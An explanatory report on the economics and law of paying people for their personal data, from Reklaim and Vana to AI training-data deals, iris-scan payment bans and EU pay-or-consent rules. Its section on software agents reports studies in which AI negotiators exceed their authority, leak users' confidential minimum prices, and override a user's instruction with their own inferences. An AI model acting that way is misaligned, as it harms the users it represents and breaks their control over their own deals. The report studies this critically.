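Reklaim, a company listed in Canada, lets people sell their data or have companies remove it. Its accounts show the finances of such a business unusually clearly. The table uses figures from Stock Analysis' *Reklaim Income Statement* (2026), in millions of Canadian dollars. Cost of revenue is the direct cost of providing what the company sells.

| Year | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
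|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 144% |
| 2022 | 2.36 | 2.49 | 106% |
| 2023 | 4.11 | 0.93 | 23% |
| 2024 | 5.08 | 0.92 | 18% |
| 2025 | 4.99 | 1.08 | 22% |

If Reklaim counts payments to consumers as a cost of revenue, it paid them at most C$1.08 million in 2025, and probably less, because this cost usually includes other things. Shared among 100,000 people, that would be C$10.80 each. If the company counts some payments as marketing instead, consumers could have received more. According to its accounts, revenue doubled between 2022 and 2025 while direct costs fell by more than half, so higher spending on data per dollar of sales didn't drive the growth.

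By September 2025, Reklaim had accumulated losses of $34.95 million, and management warned that it might not be able to continue without new financing, according to Quartr's *Reklaim (MYID) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Reklaim then reported a profit for the first quarter of 2026, which its *Revenue growth and operating leverage* (2026) credited to spending on AI and new products. By the third quarter, revenue had nearly tripled from a year earlier to C$3.16 million, and the company had been profitable for three quarters in a row, according to Quartr's *Reklaim Q3 2026 earnings summary*.

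A company that lets people sell their data can therefore make money. But the company's direct costs that quarter were only about C$0.41 million, or 13 cents per dollar of sales. Buyers' demand had grown much faster than any payments to sellers that those costs could have included.

### Vana and Verb

Newer companies hope that AI developers will pay more than advertisers did. Vana, which grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets people pool their data and decide together which companies may train AI on it. According to Quartz, Vana told Axios that it had more than a million users and that a typical payout was a few dollars. Its chief executive, Anna Kazlauskas, explained the low payouts by saying, "My data on its own isn't that valuable."

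If a million users had each received $3, Vana would have paid out $3 million. Reddit, a discussion site, gets about $60 million a year from Google for access to its users' posts. So pooling data gives people something to sell but hasn't yet brought most of them a noticeable income.

Verb, which launched in August 2026, lets each person sell their data separately. Users install a tracker that records phone activity, such as shopping and social media use. They can turn off any category and set their own price, guided by Verb's estimate. Any company the seller hasn't excluded can then buy the data. According to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training*, Verb leaves out passwords, text messages and health data, and its chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, expects AI companies to be the biggest buyers.

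This was a forecast made at launch, not a record of sales. The design also lets buyers pick the cheapest sellers, so a company that wanted a representative sample of phone users would face the same selection bias as in a reverse auction. That bias might not matter to an AI developer that needs many examples of people shopping.

Some AI companies may prefer to pay their own customers for data. The day before Verb's launch, Meta released a coding agent that costs much less if users let the company train its models on their work, Axios reported. Anyone who already wants the agent can see what the discount is worth, and Meta doesn't have to pay an intermediary.

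These companies are hard to compare because their public claims tend to leave out the most useful numbers. Member counts include people who signed up but never sold anything, so they are of little use without the number who made a sale in the past month. A few very active people can raise average earnings, so the median would better show what a typical seller gets. A large company listed as a buyer may have made only one trial purchase. Repeat purchases would be better evidence that the data were worth their price.

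Press interviews have a different weakness. They can show that a particular person received a particular sum, but a reporter looking for people who sell their data will mostly find those who have made money from it.

### Recordings made for AI

AI developers also pay people to record themselves. The rates in PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*, which draws partly on reporting by MIT Technology Review, are far higher than anything Datacoup offered:

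| Seller | What they recorded | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Welding apprentice, Chicago | Phone calls, for Neon Mobile | 50 cents a minute |
| Medical student, central Nigeria | Household tasks, for Micro1 | $15 an hour |
| Man in Los Angeles | Washing dishes and wiping a stove | $80 for two hours |

An hour of calls on Neon would earn $30 at the apprentice's rate. If the recording includes the other person on the call, the caller is also selling that person's voice and conversation, which is a direct data externality.

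The household recordings are for companies that build robots. Simulations can teach a robot acrobatics, but they model physical contact too poorly to teach it how to grasp and move things. Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, said robotics companies were spending more than $100 million a year on real-world data from collection firms.

Companies with large delivery workforces have joined this trade. In March 2026 DoorDash launched an app that pays its couriers to film household chores, record conversations in several languages and scan business premises. Uber started a comparable program in October 2025, and the division that runs it operates in 30 countries. Far more people could sign up than this market could support. If $100 million a year went entirely to DoorDash's 8 million couriers in the United States, each would get $12.50 a year.

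A buyer can get more footage for its money in Nigeria, at $15 an hour, than at the Los Angeles man's rate of $40. But a robot trained only on footage from Nigerian homes might do badly in a Californian kitchen, so the developer may have to pay for footage from both places.

### When selling data becomes paid work

The Nigerian student moves slowly while making his bed and keeps his hands in the picture. The footage wouldn't exist without the payment, and its quality depends on his effort, so recording it is closer to a job than to selling a purchase history. Neon's calls are harder to classify. The apprentice might have made them anyway, in which case he was selling a by-product of ordinary life, but someone who phones friends for longer to earn more is working.

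The highest rates in the market almost certainly pay for scarce skills. OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models, and contractors on another project earned $50 to $500 an hour for simulating the work of people such as pilots and soil scientists. These rates are not evidence that a pilot's location record or shopping history is worth more than a courier's.

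Even people who do this work can have trouble getting paid. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker for Outlier, which Scale AI owns, complained of receiving nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but wouldn't answer its specific questions about the alleged wage theft.

Filming differs from most hourly work because the company paying for it gets a recording it can keep and copy. According to PYMNTS, contributors often grant irrevocable licenses, which let companies reuse a voice or a movement in AI systems indefinitely. Contributors receive one payment, however many systems use the recording.

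The workers MIT Technology Review interviewed didn't know how the companies would store their data or which robotics firms would receive it. Some asked whether they could have the recordings deleted, and Micro1 declined to say whether it honored such requests. It's hard to see how these workers could have set a sensible price without knowing what they were giving up.

Companies that buy existing data create similar risks. Ollie Whitehouse of the security firm NCC Group warned in Communications of the ACM that a data start-up may change its business if its first plan fails, and that sellers should expect such companies to suffer security breaches. A different kind of company could then control the whole collection, including browsing data that someone had sold to one advertiser.

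### Who gets the money from AI data deals

The large payments for AI training data mostly go to companies that hold other people's material. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025, only seven of which, by its count, compensate the original creators. Kazlauskas runs Vana, which has a commercial interest in this finding. The table gives the terms the paper reports for some of these deals.

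| Material and seller | Price | Share for the people behind it |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp's journalism | Over $250 million for five years | None |
| Reddit's posts | About $60 million a year | None |
| Tempus's anonymized patient and genetic data | $200 million for three years | None |
| Freepik's stock images | About $6 million, or 2–4 cents an image | None |
| HarperCollins's nonfiction books | $5,000 a title | Half to the author |
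| Le Monde's journalism | Undisclosed | 25% to journalists |
| Video creators' unpublished footage | $1–4 a minute | Paid directly |

Individual payments can still be modest. A video maker with ten hours of unused footage could earn $600 to $2,400. A photographer with 1,000 pictures on Freepik would have received $20 to $40 even if the site had passed on every cent.

The count of seven is somewhat uncertain. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that the other 17 deals reward only intermediaries, but in their own list they mark only about half of those as giving creators nothing. They mark several as partial or unclear, including Shutterstock's deals, which fund royalties. A few entries, such as Salesforce's acquisition of the software company Informatica, aren't purchases of training data in the usual sense. Mercor, one of the seven that do pay, hires experts to produce new material, so its payments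 are wages.

In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) find that only six of 73 publicly reported deals mention sharing revenue with contributors. This is a much smaller proportion than seven in 24, partly because this count excludes deals that pay authors only a single fee or experts only an hourly wage.

They also compare $677.3 million in disclosed payments with $2,500 in disclosed revenue for contributors, and say that creators' royalties "round to almost zero". That conclusion is too strong for the data, because 57 of the 73 deals have no disclosed amount, and only one of the six sharing deals has one. The $2,500 is exactly what an author would receive as half of HarperCollins's $5,000. If that is where the figure comes from, it is the payment for one book, and the total would depend on how many authors agreed.

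There is still good evidence that most known deals make no public provision for contributors. Reddit is a particularly clear case. Quartz reported that the company had disclosed data contracts worth $203 million over two to three years, and Jia and colleagues found that the volunteers who wrote the posts received nothing. The Tempus deal is even closer to the hospital examples, since the data come from patients' bodies and illnesses. News Corp's journalists, by contrast, had already received a salary for writing the articles.

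Bargaining power seems to explain some of the exceptions. Le Monde's journalists got their 25 percent with help from their union. Individual creators usually have too little material to interest an AI developer, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, so they depend on a publisher or platform to sell it for them. Individuals can also receive large payments after their work is used without permission. The AI company Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over books, or about $3,000 a title. The settlement is more than twice the total that Jia and colleagues found for disclosed deals.

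### Employees' messages

AI developers have recently started buying companies' internal emails, chats and documents, partly to build practice environments where AI agents learn office tasks. In August 2026 Google offered $10 million for the data of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt US carrier, outbidding Mercor. The collection included 176,000 employee records, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). If the airline had divided the money equally among the people in those records, each would have received about $57.

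The price of a single message is far lower and hard to determine. Early reports mentioned 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, or less than two cents each. A court filing in November raised the number of emails to 1.9 billion, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). That would lower the price to about half a cent per email, even if the emails accounted for the collection's entire value.

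The flight attendants' union objected to the sale on privacy grounds, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, filed a brief in support. According to EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, its general counsel doubted that removing names would fully solve the problem. A message's contents can still identify its author, and may also discuss colleagues or customers.

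Founders of failed start-ups can make good money from such sales. Keelan Miskell received about $25,000 for the code of a cryptocurrency company and expected roughly $15,000 more for its workspace data. SimpleClosure, which helps companies shut down, arranged the sale. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that, according to SimpleClosure's chief executive, the company had completed nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders, or somewhat more than $10,000 a deal. By October 2026 SimpleClosure reported more than 150 deals and expected to return over $10 million by the end of the year. Reaching that total would require much larger sales than the first 100.

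Companies still in business have had bigger offers. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) reports that brokers' pitches WIRED reviewed mentioned one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files. These figures are weaker evidence than completed sales, because brokers have an incentive to name attractive figures. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026) reports that companies have sold such material for six-figure sums, often without their workers' knowledge.

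Buyers may not know what the files are worth either. Nick Heiner, who leads this work at the data company Surge AI, said one company's chat history could be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined if its conversations had more variety and depth. No company has published tests comparing AI trained on real workplace records with AI trained on the alternatives.

People who clearly own what they are selling get a different offer. In June 2026, Google invited some developers of popular Android apps to join a pilot and "get paid for sharing the code" behind their apps, SmarterArticles reported. The developers kept their rights in the code and, because the license was nonexclusive, could also sell it to others. Nobody outside the pilot knows how much Google offered.

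Users of a failing service are in a much weaker position. Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its app and user data. *Chats for Sale* (Tart, 2026) reports that the data included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2 million of which belonged to children. The opening bid was $10 million, or less than 50 cents an account, and creditors are paid first in a bankruptcy.

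## Why people are slow to join

In their 2012 proposal, Aperjis and Huberman predicted that it "might take a while" for people to discover such a market and profit from it. They expected growing demand from buyers to draw sellers in as more people noticed that they could earn money. They also mentioned that their calculations do not count the time a seller spends answering questions about prices.

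People have probably been slow to learn that they can benefit from their data. Sagar Shah, an executive at Fractal, told Communications of the ACM that fewer than 200 or 300 million people, or at most about 4 percent of the world, knew both that companies use or sell their data and that they could benefit from it. His figure was a guess rather than a survey result. Lack of awareness can't be the whole explanation, since BIGtoken claimed 16 million members and still had little revenue to share with them.

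### Twenty minutes of questions

Suppose a patient must spend 20 minutes choosing between gambles and certain payments to join, and values that time at $15 an hour, so joining costs $5. If the patient takes the certain payment each time a buyer asks for data on people like them, recovering the $5 takes five requests at $1 each, or 23 at 22 cents each. At one request a month, that is five months or almost two years.

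The market also has to last long enough for members to recover the cost of joining. If it had a 5 percent chance of closing each month, a new member could expect about 19 monthly requests before it shut. Those requests would bring in $4.18 at 22 cents each, so joining would lose money on average, though it would still be worthwhile at $1 each.

The time cost affects who joins as well as how many. Someone who values time at $60 an hour needs 20 requests at $1, or 91 at 22 cents, to cover 20 minutes of their time. For patients who want $10 for their data, a $10 payment covers only their loss of privacy, not their time. If they expected 25 requests, each with a one-in-five chance of a sale, they would need $11 per sale. If they expected only five requests, they would need $15. A market-maker who kept offering $10 would lose the people the design was meant to bring into the sample.

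Joining early is less attractive than joining later because a new market-maker knows little about what people will accept and has to ask them many questions. Aperjis and Huberman expect it to need fewer as the market matures. They also consider letting sellers set different terms for different uses, such as medical and educational research. Sellers would know better what they were agreeing to but would have more to read and answer.

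### Learning what a fair price is

A newcomer also has to judge whether an offer is any good. Heidhues and colleagues argue that people don't know at first how much they could earn from data such as a record of their search for a pair of shoes, or how much harm they would avoid by refusing to sell it, for example from companies selling exploitative financial products. Heidhues and colleagues expect people to learn with time, as first-time car buyers do.

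A data seller could compare offers much as a car buyer does, but may find harm more difficult to detect. The owner of a bad car finds out when it breaks down, whereas someone whose insurance premium rises may never learn which record, if any, was responsible. What people do learn can also become outdated when digital services change their terms. Heidhues and colleagues think this makes users reluctant to pay for privacy that a company may take away once switching has become inconvenient.

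Better-informed people will not necessarily be more willing to sell their data. When Collis and colleagues told Facebook users about a $400 figure for their data, many of those who had asked for less raised their price.

### Buyers wait for sellers, and sellers for buyers

Companies and individuals would each join a data market if the other side were already there. A drug company that wants 200 patients with a rare condition has no use for a market with 1,500 members, and those members have no reason to stay if no company ever asks for their data.

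Suppose that joining takes $5 worth of each person's time, that every request pays each member $1, and that companies make one request a year for every 10,000 members. Counting only the first year, someone who expects the market to have 20,000 members expects to earn $2 and stays out, while someone who expects 60,000 members expects to earn $6 and joins. The market can therefore stay small even though everybody would gain from a large one. A market-maker could try to make it grow by paying the first 50,000 people $5 each to sign up, at a cost of $250,000, and hoping that buyers followed. Datacoup tried something similar on a smaller scale when it paid its users out of its own funds.

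Some evidence suggests that sellers care how many buyers there are. In Alizadeh and Gilardi's first X experiment, a marketplace that required at least 25 buyers attracted more people than a single buyer did. The difference was 6.8 points, but the true one could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to 13 points. The researchers also told participants in the marketplace group that buyers had already set their maximum offers, whereas a new market has to find such buyers first.

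The offer lapsed if fewer than 25 buyers would pay a participant's price, and the participant kept the data. A start-up might find the same condition useful. It could collect people's terms first and ask for the data only once enough buyers had committed. If the market never opened, sellers would lose the time they spent answering questions, but they wouldn't have handed over any data.

Public money hasn't reliably solved the start-up problem. The EU helped fund "data spaces", shared systems through which organizations in fields such as health, transport and energy can exchange data. According to Heidhues and colleagues, few are fully operational, and participating companies are struggling to find business models that would keep the spaces running without the funding.

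### The value of waiting

Even someone who expects to gain from a sale may do better to put it off. Suppose a buyer offers $10 for a record. The sale will turn out to do either no harm or $16 worth of harm, with equal chances, and the seller will find out next year which it is. Selling now is worth

10 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 16) = $2

on average. A seller who waits can sell only if the sale turns out to be harmless, which happens half the time. That is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5, or $4.50 after taking off a tenth for the delay.

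To sell today, this person would need a price p at which

p − 8 = 0.45 × p

or about $14.55, although the expected harm is only $8. An experiment with a one-time offer would miss the extra $6.55, because a participant who refuses can't come back next year. Prices from such experiments may therefore be too low for a market that stays open.

Waiting makes sense only because the seller can't undo the disclosure. If the seller could take the record back on learning that it was harmful and return the $10 at no loss, selling now would be worth $5 and there would be no reason to delay. Waiting is also pointless if the seller learns nothing in the meantime. Selling now is better if the offer has less than a 44 percent chance of still being available later, or if the seller expects the price to drop below about $4.44. Other people's sales could push the price that low by revealing most of what the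 record contains.

If everyone waits to sell their data, nobody finds out whether selling is harmful. Others learn from what happens to the first sellers, but nobody pays those sellers extra for taking the risk.

Stefan Berthold and Rainer Böhme applied the mathematics of financial options to privacy in a chapter of Moore, Pym and Ioannidis's *Economics of Information Security and Privacy* (2010). A call option gives its holder the right, but no duty, to buy something later at an agreed price. Berthold and Böhme treat disclosure as handing the other party such an option, since the recipient can use the data later or never. In their basic version, using the data costs the recipient nothing. They measure the option's value by how much the data will help to identify the person:

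value = chance that the fact still applies × information it then gives, on average

A fact about a person gives one bit of information if it is true of half the population, and two bits if it is true of a quarter.

In one example, 70 percent of people use a certain web browser, so knowing that somebody uses it gives only 0.515 bits of information about them. The browser then becomes unpopular. After 100 periods the person has probably stopped using it too, but the disclosure now gives 1.070 bits, about twice as much, because the few remaining users are easy to single out. In another example, a browser that 30 percent of people use becomes common, and the information from the disclosure falls from 1.737 bits to 0.007. Someone who judged a disclosure by how revealing it is today could badly underestimate or overestimate how revealing it will be later.

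Berthold and Böhme's chapter explains why a careful person might hesitate, but it doesn't show that people do. Its numbers are illustrative, and they warn that measurement problems and people's limited ability to calculate would remain serious obstacles in practice. A result in bits also has to be converted into dollars of harm before anyone can compare it with a price. Some people in Cofone's voucher experiment waited for more details, but the experiment can't show how many of them wanted the information.

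Heidhues and colleagues suggest that the law could limit how long companies store personal data. They think sellers would then have a much shorter period to worry about, and advertisers would lose little because data for targeted advertising soon lose their value anyway.

### The platforms' interest and the pull of defaults

Google and Meta don't have the start-up problem because they already deal with enormous numbers of users and advertisers. They could offer users a menu of payments for different amounts of data without an intermediary. A small website that someone visits once can't do this, because its trades are worth too little to justify building the system.

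The companies best able to start a market have the least reason to do so. Heidhues and colleagues argue that platforms prefer neither to explain what data they collect nor to pay for it, because they earn more under the present arrangement. They cite research finding that advertisements on Meta sell for more when data from outside Meta help target them. Users who refused to share such data, or charged for it, would reduce that income. Meta's discount on its coding agent suggests that platforms do pay when they cannot otherwise get the data.

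Defaults and inertia help to keep people giving their data to platforms for free instead of selling it. On many services, people give their data away if they do nothing or click the most prominent button. To sell it through a data market, they have to find one, register and answer questions.

*An Automated Negotiation Agent for Permission Management* (Baarslag, Alan and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which some students chose what to share from their own phones on a screen with random starting settings. Their final choices matched those settings about 60 percent of the time, compared with the about 50 percent expected if the settings had made no difference. Some students said in interviews that they had forgotten to change a setting. The effect is modest, but the students were in a laboratory with real money at stake, so they had good reason to pay attention. Starting settings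 probably have more influence on people who are clicking through a consent screen to get to something else.

Heidhues and colleagues want to reverse the default, so that people who do nothing get the free service with little data collection. A platform that wanted more data would then have to offer people something in return.

### Delay or refusal?

All of this assumes that people would sell their data under better conditions. They may think the sums are too small, or dislike the idea of selling it.

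The first possibility overlaps with the economic reasons. Nobody would worry about 20 minutes of questions if each request paid $100, and a high enough price would also make up for the value of waiting. But actual payments are far lower. Vana's typical payout of a few dollars may not cover even the $5 in time, and the median Facebook user in Collis and colleagues' experiment wanted $750 for an archive. Stephan Baldwin, who runs a marketing company for homes for the elderly, told Communications of the ACM, "Data in bulk is expensive, but your data as an individual is not." He thought the benefits of selling didn't yet outweigh the risks. Invisibly, a data company, also concluded that one person's data were worth little, and decided to offer people control over the articles and advertisements they saw, with payment as an extra.

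Dislike of the trade is different because a higher price may not overcome it. Many of Nielsen's participants refused to put any price on users' data, although the seller in that study was a website owner. The reasons people gave Alizadeh and Gilardi are more encouraging for a market-maker, who could supply all the information they lacked. In the first experiment, about a third of participants declined to share their X data. Of these, 60 percent were concerned about who would use the data, 58 percent were concerned about the purpose of the study, and 45 percent weren't sure what their archive contained. The answers in the second experiment were similar. However, participants picked their reasons from a list, and someone who just didn't like the idea may have ticked the most sensible-sounding ones.

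On this evidence, low payments probably explain more than either caution or distaste. To find out, a market-maker could vary its offer at random and see who signed up:

| Change to the offer | If people are waiting to learn the harm | If the sums are too small | If they object to the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the payment | Some more join | Many more join | Hardly any more join |
| Guarantee deletion on request | Many more join | Little change | Hardly any more join |
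| Repeat the same offer after a year without problems | Many more join | Little change | Hardly any more join |

People may be slow to join a data market because the payment is too low or because they object to how their data would be used, and a count of total members mixes these groups together. To separate them, the market-maker would need to record the price each person saw, including people who declined. The timing of departures would also help. Members who leave just after their first payment have probably found it disappointing, while those who leave when they hear about a resale are more likely to object to the use of their data. A guarantee against resale might reassure the second group, but it would have to be believable, which is difficult once a buyer has a copy.

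### Letting software do the selling

Software that sold data on a person's behalf could remove much of the work. If it cut the 20 minutes of questions to two, joining would cost 50 cents, and payments for three requests, at 22 cents each, would cover that. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, predicts that such software will dramatically reduce the cost of making deals, and that users will weigh the quality of its decisions against the effort it saves them. Heidhues and colleagues also think AI agents could carry out a person's instructions each time a request arrives, where the law allows it.

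In a phone experiment, Baarslag and colleagues tested an early version of a software agent that negotiates data sharing for its user. They offered 66 students up to £1 a round for access to their contacts, messages, apps, photos and browsing history, and told them that a public website would display whatever they shared. For half of the students, the agent first negotiated a deal based on their behaviour so far, and this deal set their starting settings. These students made fewer changes than those who began with random settings, and were more likely to find the settings appropriate.

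But the agent didn't save them any effort. They took about as long, reported a similar workload and asked for slightly more quotes. They didn't know that an agent was involved, so they checked every deal. Baarslag and colleagues expect very different results from a fully automatic version, but people may not want one. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Zhu et al., 2026), more than 200 people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when the AI negotiated for them.

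An accurate agent could also interfere with learning. In the phone experiment, some students tried options they hadn't considered until a random setting drew attention to them, and they didn't necessarily regret it. An agent that always repeated a person's past choices would prevent such discoveries. This is a particular drawback in a new market, where people have made those choices with very little experience.

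It is doubtful that today's AI models would bargain faithfully. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 downloadable models on negotiations such as refunds, medical bills and private sales. A model succeeded if it reached the right outcome without exceeding its authority, accepting a worse deal than its user allowed or giving away confidential information. Success rates ranged from 6 to 75 percent, and 48 percent of agreements broke at least one of these rules.

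The most relevant mistake for a data market is revealing the lowest price a person would accept. This happened in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu measured the loss with a simple rule-based agent that captured 70 percent of the possible gain on average. Adding one sentence that stated the lowest acceptable price reduced the gain to zero. A patient willing to sell a record for two cents could get two cents instead of $10 because of the same mistake.

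Liu programmed the other side to exploit every such slip, which AI negotiators often fail to do. Liu also ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and more capable models might do much better. Having a computer draw the price at random, as in many of the experiments, could also remove the danger, because an agent could then state its user's true minimum without lowering the payment. The minimum may still reveal something about what the record contains.

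Better agents would bring a different problem if only some people had them. *Project Deal* describes a week in December 2025 when Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell its employees' belongings. According to NDTV, the 69 participants had $100 each to spend. Liu cites Anthropic's finding that model quality affected prices but that users didn't notice the difference. Two people selling identical records could likewise receive different amounts because one had a weaker agent, and the one who received less, unaware of the difference, would have no reason to switch.

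An agent may also put what it infers about a person ahead of the person's instructions. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes an agent that infers a user has a high income and suggests an expensive option, even though the user asked for the cheapest. Similarly, an agent selling a user's data might infer that the user needs money quickly and accept a poor offer.

The agent needs access to a person's data before it can sell any of it. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, notes that agents may ask for passwords, financial and health records and past messages, and become more useful the more they can see. Someone who is holding off because disclosure can't be undone would disclose more by giving an agent all of this than through most of the sales it would arrange.

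## Legal decisions on paying for personal data

Disclosing personal data can't be undone, so some people hesitate before selling it. Someone who needs money this week may feel unable to take that time, and some regulators and privacy advocates think this is a reason to ban such payments.

### Consent from people who need the money

Companies often rely on people's consent to use their data, and under European and Brazilian law consent counts only if the person gives it freely. Somebody with savings can decide whether to accept $100 according to how much they mind sharing their data. Somebody behind on the rent may accept the same offer whatever they think about privacy, which is close to a forced choice.

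In *Paying for Iris Scans*, an analysis for EPIC, Sherman (2025) argues that when people are paid for their data, the rich can afford to refuse while people in poverty become more heavily surveilled, and companies and governments can blame those who sold their data. Sherman quotes a worker at a Nairobi bus terminal who had heard that an iris-scanning booth there paid people: "The money will help me. Right now life isn't easy."

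Paying more doesn't answer this objection. A higher price compensates for more of the harm, but it is also harder for a poor person to turn down. Showing that both sides gain doesn't answer it either. Most democracies forbid people to sell their votes, because political power would otherwise depend on income. Someone who sees privacy as a similar right won't be persuaded by a model in which poorer customers benefit.

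But a ban also hurts the same people, because they still need money and have one fewer way to get it. The case for a ban is strongest if sellers don't understand what they are giving up, can't get it back, and live in an area the buyer chose because people there are in need. Brazil's data protection authority thought these conditions applied in São Paulo.

### The ban on paying for iris scans

Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, runs a project called World. Its ball-shaped camera scans people's irises to give each person a World ID, digital proof of being a unique living human, and the company rewarded them with a cryptocurrency, Worldcoin. Mercado&Consumo reported that more than 400,000 people in São Paulo had registered at 48 sites by early 2025, many of them socially vulnerable and interested only in quick money. Each received R$300 to R$700, according to prosecutors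 cited in *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas* (Gonçalves, 2026). That is between a fifth and almost half of Brazil's monthly minimum wage in 2025.

People clearly do sometimes join a data market quickly. But the company paid them in a currency its own project had created, so the payments don't show what any buyer would have spent on the iris scans. Payment in this currency also made it hard for sellers to know what price they had accepted. Users later reported trouble with the app for accessing their cryptocurrency, according to Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025).

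In January 2025 the authority, known as the ANPD, ordered the company to stop paying for scans. Sabbat (2025), one of its directors, explains the reasoning in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*. Consent has to be free and informed, and the standard is higher for sensitive data such as biometrics. The money seemed to be many people's main or only reason for agreeing, and they gave little thought to later risks or even to the purpose of the scan. Many didn't appear to know that they were helping to create a global digital identity. The ANPD thought that people in greater financial need were under more pressure to agree, and noted that the company had concentrated its sites on the city's outskirts and in places with many low-income passers-by. It was also concerned that nobody could reverse the processing afterwards.

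The company replied that its service complied with all Brazilian laws, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil bans Sam Altman’s Tools for Humanity from paying for iris scans* (2025). It appealed, lost in February and suspended scanning in Brazil, as MLex's *Tools for Humanity temporarily pauses biometric data collection in Brazil* (2025) reports. It then tried twice to restart.

In March the company proposed moving the reward to a separate mini-app. Users would have to install it themselves, and it would release Worldcoin gradually as they used the service. Staff at the scanning sites would no longer help anyone claim the reward. The company argued that the money would then reward people for using the app rather than for being scanned. It also wanted to justify the scans as fraud prevention instead of relying on consent.

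The ANPD's board rejected both ideas, adopting Miola's opinion in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD* (2025). Miola reasoned that people would still be paid for having had their irises scanned, and that the order was to stop the payments, not to separate them from the scans. Switching the legal basis from consent to fraud prevention looked to Miola like an attempt to evade the order, since the scans had not changed, and it would have removed people's right to withdraw consent. The company had called consent the legal basis that protects people best, but said the order made it unworkable for its strategy. Miola answered that the company had to change its strategy, and the board set a fine of R$50,000 a day if it resumed on the proposed terms.

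The company next proposed a referral program. People would get nothing for their own scan, but after 24 hours they could invite friends and earn Worldcoin for each one who was scanned. The ANPD's technical staff thought this broke the direct link between data and money. The board disagreed in August 2025, because every payment would still depend on a new scan. If each newcomer came by invitation, the company would pay one reward per scan, much as before. People would also have a reason to recruit friends and relatives, who would then face social as well as financial pressure to consent.

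The ANPD's provisional order lets a resident of São Paulo give away an iris scan but not sell it for R$500, which is roughly how most countries treat kidneys. This makes sense if the aim is to keep money out of the decision, but not if the scan itself is what harms people. Miola stresses that, after a full investigation, the ANPD could still find the consent valid or invalid.

In July 2026, São Paulo prosecutors sued Tools for Humanity and a Brazilian subsidiary of Amazon for R$240 million, or about R$600 per person whose irises were scanned. The prosecutors also want the companies to preserve the data and hand over contracts and technical reports on how they stored it (Albuquerque 2026, *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris*). Tools for Humanity denies wrongdoing.

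### Pay or consent in Europe

The European dispute is mostly about platforms that charge people for privacy. Under *pay or consent*, a platform lets users choose between paying a fee and accepting tracking for advertising. The rights-based objection applies here too, because a fee that well-paid users hardly notice may leave poor users with no real alternative to tracking.

The European Data Protection Board, a committee of the member states' privacy authorities, wrote in 2019 that "personal data cannot be considered as a tradeable commodity". The statement comes from guidelines on a narrower subject, the European rule that lets a company use data it needs to carry out a contract, such as a delivery address. The board didn't want platforms to treat tracking as part of such a contract. It accepted that people can agree to the use of their data, but said they can't trade away their fundamental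 rights by doing so.

Heidhues and colleagues think the board's position leaves no room for a market, because nobody has a reason to share data if a platform must offer the same service for free without processing any personal data and cannot offer anything extra to people who share more. They find the board's 2024 opinion on pay or consent ambiguous. The board seemed to allow large platforms to charge a reasonable fee for a version without behavioral advertising, but it also said that platforms that charge should consider adding a free version with advertisements that use less personal data, or none.

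In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million after finding that its version of pay or consent broke the Digital Markets Act, which applies only to gatekeepers. Meta had launched the offer in November 2023 at €9.99 a month on the web, and users could avoid full tracking on Facebook and Instagram only by paying.

Meta had already cut the fee to €5.99 in November 2024 and added a free version with less personalized advertising. In December 2025 it agreed to change the offer again from January 2026, so that EU users could choose either to share all their data and see fully personalized ads or to share less data and see ads with more limited personalization.

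The Commission was deciding whether Meta had given people a real alternative to tracking. It did not rule on whether Meta could pay them to accept tracking once they had one.

### A menu with a free private option

Heidhues and colleagues want gatekeepers to offer the same service on three sets of terms. Users could have it free with little tracking, receive a benefit for being tracked across the internet, or pay to avoid both data collection and advertisements. Bruegel's *Europe needs a regulated market for personal data* (2026), a summary of the proposal, suggests making the free version with little tracking the default.

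Suppose tracking raises a platform's monthly advertising revenue per user from €2 to €5. The table compares a €6 fee for privacy with an offer to pay users €2 a month for permission to track them. The comparison leaves out the small loss of privacy in the free version.

| User's monthly loss from tracking | Pay €6 or consent | Three-option menu |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | Consents and receives nothing | Accepts tracking for €2 |
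| €4 | Consents and receives nothing | Uses the free version |
| €8 | Pays €6 | Uses the free version |

With pay or consent, the platform tracks the user who loses €4 even though it gains only €3 from tracking. The menu prevents this, and the user who hardly minds being tracked gets paid. The platform earns less from all three users, so it would have a reason to make the free version worse, perhaps by adding more advertisements or hiding the button that selects it.

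Heidhues and colleagues would therefore have a regulator oversee how platforms present the choice. The regulator would compare different designs in experiments, interview users afterwards and require platforms to use the more neutral designs. It would also ban some trades, such as those in sensitive data, and probably the targeting of children or of people with addictions. The researchers acknowledge a drawback, since some people would welcome advertisements that help them manage an illness.

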